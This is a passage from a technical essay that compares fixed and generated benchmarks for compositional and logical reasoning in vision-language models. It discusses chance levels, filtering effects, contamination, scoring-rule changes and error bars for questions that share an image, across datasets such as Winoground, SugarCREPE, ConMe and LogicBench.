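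| Memorised items | New items on demand | Photographs and records are public | Public after release |
| Vocabulary and scenes | Usually a few shapes and colours | Over a thousand kinds of object | Whatever the writers can photograph or find |
| Likeness to real use | Low | Real photographs, template questions | Highest of the three |
| Comparing scores over time | Needs the same settings and old models to rerun | Same items every year | Same items every year, if the scoring stays the same |

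The approach in the middle column has two weaknesses. Annotators leave things out, and COVR reports that automatic checks miss some of the resulting errors. The builder also has to use existing photographs as they are. A program can recolour one cube in a rendered scene and leave the rest unchanged, but Visual Genome is unlikely to contain two photographs of a kitchen that differ only in the colour of a chair.

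### How people and language models wrote the fixed datasets

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, relied on four experts, who wrote 400 items by hand. Each item has two photographs and two captions with the same words in a different order, such as "the tree is in the shopping cart" and the same sentence with the tree and the cart swapped. Leaving aside the word "the", the captions differ only in the order of the variables in one relation:

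∃x ∃y (Tree(x) ∧ Cart(y) ∧ In(x, y))

∃x ∃y (Tree(x) ∧ Cart(y) ∧ In(y, x))

Each caption is right for one of the photographs, so a model gains nothing by always preferring the more natural caption. The model scores all four combinations of caption and photograph. The strictest measure, the group score, counts an item as correct only if both right combinations score higher than both wrong ones. Random scores would rank the two right combinations highest one time in six, so chance is 16.7%.

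In 2022, crowd workers had a group score of 85.5%, and the best model, VinVL, had 14.5%. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) report in *Test-Time Matching* that GPT-4.1 had reached 69.75% by September 2025. They used GPT-4.1 because GPT-5 did not then provide the probabilities they needed for scoring, so the best models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

Some Winoground failures have causes other than poor compositional reasoning. One item contrasts a fire truck with a truck fire, and another describes a zebra by its first and last letters. Even crowd workers scored only 41% on the items that experts had tagged as depending on idiom or subtle preferences between readings.

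Expert writing is slow, so later datasets used language models. *SugarCREPE* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) started from human-written captions for photographs in the COCO collection. ChatGPT changed each caption by replacing, swapping or adding an object or attribute, or by replacing a relation. The researchers then checked the results by hand, because a changed caption can still be true, for example when "child" becomes "girl" and the child in the photograph is a girl.

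The last step was to remove clues in the wording. Two text-only models rated how plausible and how grammatical each caption was. For every pair, the researchers subtracted the wrong caption's ratings from the right caption's, and they kept equal numbers of pairs with opposite differences. Neither rating could then be used to pick the right caption, although other text-only models could still detect clues. The final set has 7,512 pairs. It leaves out negation because a caption containing "not" would nearly always have been the wrong one, so SugarCREPE largely tests "some" and "and".

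By 2024, several generative models scored around 90% on SugarCREPE, and small open models of 2026 reach about 95%. Huang, Lin and colleagues built *ConMe* to provide harder questions about some of the same photographs. GPT-4V and four open VLMs each described a photograph. GPT-4V then wrote questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, about details the other four had missed. After seeing how those models answered, it wrote a second round. The researchers discarded every question that all four got right, which left 24,347 questions about 919 photographs.

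The four models averaged 88% on SugarCREPE and 57% on ConMe, but much of this drop comes from the final filter. LLaVA 1.6, one of the four, answered about 80% of the second-round questions correctly before the filter and 57% to 58% after it. Any filter of this kind lowers the scores of the models it uses. Even if four models each scored 80% and made unrelated errors, it would bring them down to

(0.8 − 0.8⁴) / (1 − 0.8⁴) = 66%

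GPT-4V and the two models that took no part in the filtering are a fairer measure. They lost 11 to 15 points.

About 20% of the questions that Huang and colleagues checked by hand were faulty. They still consider the full set trustworthy, because the seven models they tested averaged 65.3% on all the questions and 64.8% on 1,000 checked ones. This agreement is puzzling because, if a fifth of the reference answers were reversed, a model with a true accuracy of 82% would score about 69%. GPT-4V scored 81.8% on the checked questions and 80.1% on the full set. Either most of the faulty questions had some other defect, or the models tend to make the same mistakes that GPT-4V made when it wrote the questions.

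### Logical words in captions of photographs

*Logic Unseen* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LogicBench, a visual benchmark built around words such as "or", "not" and "if". A program searched human-written captions for nine kinds of logical structure. Five language models then altered the logic of each caption, and experts reviewed the results. The largest part has 8,788 questions about photographs, each with one right caption and three wrong ones. Other parts cover videos, traffic accidents and medical images.

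People scored 96.3% on a sample of the photograph questions. OpenAI's CLIP models scored 37% to 39%, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best existing CLIP-type model scored 60.0%. LLaVA-1.5, the only generative model in the comparison, scored 63.9%, but it dates from 2023, so its score is a poor guide to current VLMs.

LogicBench covers connectives that SugarCREPE leaves out, but it also includes "because", which no connective in first-order logic can express. Whether "the road is slippery because it is raining" is true depends on more than whether each half is true. The treatment of "or" is a bigger problem. Zhou and colleagues give an example of a logical error in which a caption about a man holding a spatula and a pan is changed to "a spatula or a pan", but the new caption is also true by the rule for ∨. For the medical questions, they told the language models to make wrong options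 by joining one correct and one incorrect clause with "or", which again gives a true statement in logic. Because the task is to pick the most accurate caption, a model can still prefer "and" as more informative, but that requires knowing what people usually mean by "or", which formal logic does not cover.

### Are synthetic scenes too easy?

In *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science*, Hoehing, Rushe and colleagues (2025) argue against testing models on synthetic images. They point out that models have been close to perfect on CLEVR for years but still struggle with real photographs. Slight changes to an image can also change a model's output, so success on rendered shapes may not carry over to photographs.

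Their own benchmark, RocketScience, has 482 pairs of a new photograph and a caption, in matched groups of two. The captions in a group differ only in where things are, as in "a chair to the left of a table" and "a table to the left of a chair". A generative model has to make four choices per group: the right caption for each photograph, and the right photograph for each caption. These were some of the shares of groups with all four choices right, in per cent:

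| | All four right |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason first | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 |
| o4-mini | 89 |
| People | 95 |

Hoehing and colleagues conclude that models without step-by-step reasoning perform at chance level, which they put at 17%. But that is the chance level for models that score all four combinations, as in Winoground. Four separate guesses are all correct only (1/2)⁴ = 6% of the time, and a model that always picks the first option never gets a whole group right. If GPT-4o's errors were independent, its score of 19% would mean that it got about 66% of single choices right. The same calculation gives about 97% for o4-mini.

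The contrast with CLEVR therefore partly reflects how answers are scored, and it also compares different kinds of system. The systems that scored 97% to 99% on CLEVR had trained on it, while the models in the table had not trained on RocketScience. InternVL2.5, which had no special training for CLEVR, scored about 90% on it. If its errors were independent, it would answer four questions in a row correctly only 66% of the time.

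Another of their experiments weakens the case for using photographs. When they asked GPT-4o for boxes around the two objects in a picture, the boxes were in the correct left-to-right order about 93% of the time. Yet GPT-4o got all four choices right in only 8% of the groups about left and right. It could find real objects in real rooms but had trouble relating them to the caption. A test with plain shapes should be able to expose the same problem.

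Another, more general reply is that a diagnostic test need not resemble everyday use. Opticians test eyesight with rows of unconnected letters, which people rarely read elsewhere. A model that mishandles "every cube has the same colour as some sphere" for an image of five clean shapes is unlikely to do better with the same sentence pattern for a cluttered kitchen. Success with the shapes is much weaker evidence of success with the kitchen, since a model can handle the pattern and still fail to recognise the objects there. This reply assumes that the model recognises rendered shapes at least as well as real objects, which needs checking.

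*What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) presents Common-O Bench, in which a model sees two pictures and has to list exactly the objects that appear in both. About 45% of the examples use new photographs, and the rest use scenes from a video-game engine. The models generally did better on the photographs. Ross and colleagues suggest this is because the rendered scenes had unfamiliar backgrounds, such as green marble, and odd proportions, such as a rubber duck the size of a remote control. The gap was small for the weakest models because their accuracy was low even on the photographs. GPT-4o had the highest overall score, 35%, but none of the models tested is recent.

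The Common-O result shows that synthetic pictures are not always easier than real ones, and that a low score on them may come from their unusual look. It doesn't show that rendering itself makes a picture harder, because the two halves of Common-O also differ in their backgrounds and object sizes.

### Plain and realistic versions of the same scene

*Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) makes a closer comparison using an image generator. A program chooses two or three objects and gives them colours or positions. The image generator then draws them twice, once on a white background with a bare caption and once in a realistic setting with a more natural caption. An object detector and a VLM, Gemma-3-12B, check each picture. Their judgements agreed with people's 94% to 98% of the time.

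These checks removed most of the harder pictures. Of 100,000 planned scenes with three coloured objects, only about 3% passed in either version. These were scenes that the generator could draw and Gemma could read, so they may be easier than average, especially for Gemma, which was also one of the models tested.

The realistic setting made colours harder and positions easier for CLIP-type models. When SigLIP 2 Giant had to choose between the true caption and one with two colours swapped, its score fell from 72.1% on the plain pictures to 69.0% on the realistic versions. When the false caption swapped the two objects' positions instead, its score rose from 61.4% to 75.2%. Sbrolli and colleagues think background clutter interferes with colours, while a full scene offers cues about position. But the captions changed along with the pictures, so either change could explain the results.

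A second test adds false captions that repeat a colour or an object, such as "a red cube and a red sphere". Scores fell sharply, and Sbrolli and colleagues take this as a sign of a deeper flaw than mixing up colours. But some of the fall comes from the larger number of options. With two coloured objects, the first test has one false caption and the second has 15, so chance falls from 50% to 6.25%. SigLIP 2 Giant scored 74.0% and 54.3% on all the plain two-object colour pictures. If chance is rescaled to 0% and a perfect score to 100%, these become 48% and 51%, so the model did no worse on the second test. With three objects, the problem looks real, because a large fall remains after rescaling. InternVL3-14B, a generative model, scored 82.5% against 5 false captions and 39.8% against 728, which rescale to 79% and 40%.

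### Does success on one test carry over to another?

If a generated test and a fixed dataset measure the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other. SugarCREPE and Auto-Comp have a few models in common. Gandhi and colleagues, who built the caption test SCoDA, supplied the SugarCREPE scores here, and the Auto-Comp scores are for swapped colours on plain two-object pictures (all in per cent):

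| Model | SugarCREPE | Auto-Comp |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, B/32 size | 81.0 | 55.2 |
| NegCLIP | 85.0 | 59.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | 84.4 | 72.0–74.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 91.3 | 88.3 |

The weakest and strongest of the four models are the same on SugarCREPE and Auto-Comp, but the middle two swap places. NegCLIP is just ahead of SigLIP 2 on SugarCREPE and at least 12 points behind it on Auto-Comp. Part of NegCLIP's gain may come from its training on wrong captions much like SugarCREPE's. Four models are too few to establish this, and the versions of CLIP and SigLIP 2 may differ between the two studies.

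A correlation over more models would be better evidence, but many would be needed. With ten models, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.89. Even a high correlation could arise just because newer and larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so it is more informative to compare how the two tests rank models of similar overall strength.

Models trained on human-written questions can do poorly on composed ones even when the photographs stay the same, as LXMERT did when it fell to near chance on VQA-LOL. A drop between VQA and GQA would be harder to interpret because the two datasets score answers differently. VQA accepts any answer that enough of its annotators gave, whereas GQA has one reference answer per question. A model could lose marks on GQA for answering "couch" when the scene graph has "sofa".

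To find out which matters, the pictures or the questions, a tester could photograph real painted blocks arranged according to a generated scene record. The questions and reference answers would stay the same, and only the look of the picture would change.

### Memorised answers and practice

Once a fixed dataset is public, its items can end up in training data. The risk is especially high for SugarCREPE because its correct captions come from COCO, which is older than the benchmark and widely used for training. A model trained on the original caption may choose it over ChatGPT's altered version without using the photograph. Hoehing and colleagues and Ross and colleagues took new photographs to avoid this problem, but both groups then released them. Hoehing and colleagues accept that datasets leak over time, and argue that a benchmark's difficulty is best judged when it first appears.

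Test makers can replace the items in a generated test at any time, so no model can have memorised the answers. But a developer can still train a model on a million other items from the same program. Most of the gain from this training may not depend on the visual input, as Brown and colleagues found when they trained a video model on new questions from VSI-Bench's templates.

Training experiments by Zhou and colleagues show the same danger in a fixed dataset whose wrong captions follow a recipe. They fine-tuned CLIP on COCO captions that the same five language models had altered in the same way, using three training tasks together. Its score on LogicBench's photograph questions rose from 38.6% to 81.9%. They also tried the tasks separately:

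| Training | LogicBench, photographs | Finding the right COCO photograph |
|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 38.6% | 30.4% |
| Choosing the right caption from four | 91.3% | 0.2% |
| Naming the kind of logic in a caption | 71.0% | 0.02% |
| All three tasks | 81.9% | 42.5% |

The network with the highest LogicBench score had almost entirely lost the ability to match captions with photographs. The network in the third row was trained on a task that used only text, but it still picked the right caption 71% of the time. The altered captions must therefore differ from the originals in ways that have little to do with the picture. The full version kept its ability to match captions with photographs, but some of its gain on LogicBench may come from these same differences.

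To detect whether a model has practised on a public generator, a tester can keep some formula patterns out of the public version, or write a second, private generator with different wording and a different style of picture. A model that has learned regularities in the public generator's output instead of the logic should do worse on the private questions.

### When the items stay the same and the score doesn't

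Fixed datasets make it easy to compare models from different years, since every model gets the same items. But scoring methods can change. Zhu and colleagues argue that Winoground's group score is too strict, and propose to count an item as correct if the two right combinations have a higher total than the two wrong ones. Take these scores:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
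| Photograph 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Caption 1 belongs with photograph 1 and caption 2 with photograph 2. The group score is 0, because caption 2 scores higher with the wrong photograph (0.6) than with the right one (0.5). Under the new rule the item counts as correct, because the right pairings have a higher total score (0.9 + 0.5) than the wrong ones (0.6 + 0.2).

The new rule raised GPT-4.1's score from 69.75% to 91.38% and that of SigLIP-B16, a much weaker model, from 10.25% to 67%. It also raised the chance score from 16.7% to 50%, because there are only two ways to match two captions with two photographs. GPT-4.1 rose from 64% to 83% of the distance between chance and a perfect score, and SigLIP-B16 rose from below zero to 34%. The old rule therefore understated both models' ability, but part of the raw gain came from the higher chance score.

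GPT-4.1's new score is not comparable with the human score of 85.5%, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as the first to surpass that score. The new rule assumes that each caption matches exactly one photograph. The crowd workers did not know this, and they saw only one photograph and one caption at a time. Thrush and colleagues expected people to score substantially higher if they saw both photographs and both captions together.

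Zhu and colleagues then trained SigLIP-B16 on its own most confident matches from the test, without the reference answers, which raised its score to 72.5%. Depending on the method, the same model scores 10%, 67% or 72.5% on the same 400 items, so a Winoground score means little unless the method is reported with it.

A generated test can use new items while keeping the same scoring method. If two models each score about 50% on separate samples of 1,000 independent yes/no questions, the difference between their scores has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. Testing an old and a new model on the same fresh items makes the comparison more precise, but companies withdraw old models. The tester should therefore keep the original items and publish the generator's version and settings. Otherwise, the effect of a change in the renderer or the mix of formulas could be mistaken for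 an improvement in the models.

### Error bars when questions share a scene

The usual margin for an accuracy a on n questions comes from the standard error

√(a(1 − a) / n)

and assumes that the questions are independent. Questions about one picture rarely are. If a model sees the blue sphere E in the five-object scene as green, it will probably get "Is E blue?" wrong and also "Does every cube have the same colour as some sphere?". One misreading then counts as two errors.

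If each image has m questions, and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two questions about the same image, the true variance is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Even a small correlation matters when m is large. These are the 95% margins in points, for an accuracy of 65% on ConMe and 50% on the yes/no questions of Hob-VL, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues:

| Questions | Images | Margin if independent | If ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.3 |
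|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConMe: 24,347 | 919 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Hob-VL, rendered: 4,000 | 1,000 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Hob-VL, photographs: 2,000 | 46 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 8.1 |

The values of ρ here are only for illustration. A tester who has the result for every question can work out the standard error directly. For each image, add up the differences between the model's results (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and its overall accuracy a. If the total for image g is e_g, the standard error is approximately

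√(sum of all e_g²) / n

Errors that occur together in one image are summed before they are squared, so they count for more. Even this estimate is rough with as few as 46 images.

Questions can also share a formula. If a test has 1,000 scenes but only ten sentence patterns, a model that processes one pattern incorrectly may get 100 questions wrong for a single reason. The margin of error should then account for both shared scenes and shared formulas. One way is to add the variance with questions grouped by scene to the variance with questions grouped by pattern, then subtract the variance with questions ungrouped. Even with this correction, ten patterns are too few to support a conclusion about formulas in general.

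Simple error bars are sometimes too wide. Suppose each question comes with two scenes, one where the answer is "yes" and one where it is "no". A model that always answers "yes" gets one of each pair right, so it scores 50% on every sample and its error bar should have zero width. Grouping the results by pair also handles this case correctly.

A generator can avoid most of the overlap by creating a new scene and a new formula for every question, or for every matched pair. This takes very little effort with rendered shapes. Each new photograph takes someone's time, so people who build photograph datasets have a strong reason to ask many questions about each picture.
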